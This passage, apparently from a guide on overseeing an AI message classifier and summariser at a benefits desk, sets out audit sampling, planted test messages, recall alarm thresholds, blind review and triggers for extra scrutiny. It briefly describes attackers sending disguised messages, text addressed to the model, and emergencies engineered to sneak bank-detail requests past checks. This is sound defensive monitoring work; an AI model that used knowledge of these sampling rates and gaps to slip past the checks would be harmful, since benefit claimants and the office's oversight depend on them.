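| Other cleared messages, chosen at random | 60 | Find unexpected failures and campaigns |
| Summaries compared with originals | 20 | Find omissions |
| Planted messages | 20 | Measure recall |

This comes to 2,493. The numbers are illustrative, but the checks differ greatly in how many misses they would find. If staff wrongly dismiss 19 serious messages a day, rereading 100 of the dismissed messages gets about one of those people back to a caseworker every day. The 100 messages near the threshold contain a miss about once a week. The 60 random messages would take over two years, on average, to turn up one accidental miss. An office that cared only about accidents would move most of those 60 checks to the dismissed flags.

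The random checks are worth keeping for other reasons. If a program sent 500 disguised messages a day, people making 60 random checks a day would have a 95% chance of opening at least one within about ten days. If a year's random checks, almost 22,000 messages, turned up no accidental misses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 13 a day on misses far from the threshold, provided the rate had stayed steady.

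Staff shouldn't know why they have been given a message to check. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first judge each document without knowing how the tool classified it, since people who know a document comes from the discard pile expect to find nothing. The reviewers then recheck the cases where they disagreed with the tool and record every decision they change. At the desk, software could mix the cleared, dismissed and planted messages into the ordinary queue.

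The planted messages give the clearest early warning. At 20 a day, the desk has 60 results every three days. The classifier will miss eight or more of the 60 about 1% of the time if recall is still 95%, but about 93% of the time if recall has fallen to 80%. Eight misses is therefore a good threshold for starting extra review. It should cause roughly one false alarm a year, and it would catch a decline that changes the daily number of flags by less than 1%.

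Other events should trigger extra review before the statistics show a problem. When staff confirm a miss, they should search the cleared pile for similar messages the same day. The old error rates no longer apply when the supplier updates the model or the office changes the threshold or the summariser's instructions, so the desk should double its planted messages and summary comparisons for a week or two. The same goes for a new benefit, a new language or a failed payment run. A burst of nearly identical messages, a sudden jump in flags or any text that addresses the model should go to someone who knows about attacks.

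An alarming number can be wrong. When Pinterest's estimates rise sharply, the company relabels the same posts and has experts examine the ones that contributed most to the rise before accepting that anything has changed. The desk can do the same with its weighted results, where a single miss from deep in the cleared pile may account for the whole increase. But caseworkers should phone the customer who was missed at once, whether or not the increase turns out to be real.

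Extra review also needs extra people, because the normal schedule leaves only seven places free. The desk should arrange in advance to borrow staff from another team. If none are available, it can suspend the summary comparisons and the checks near the threshold for a few days. It should keep the checks on bank details, since an attacker may have caused the emergency to get one of those requests through.
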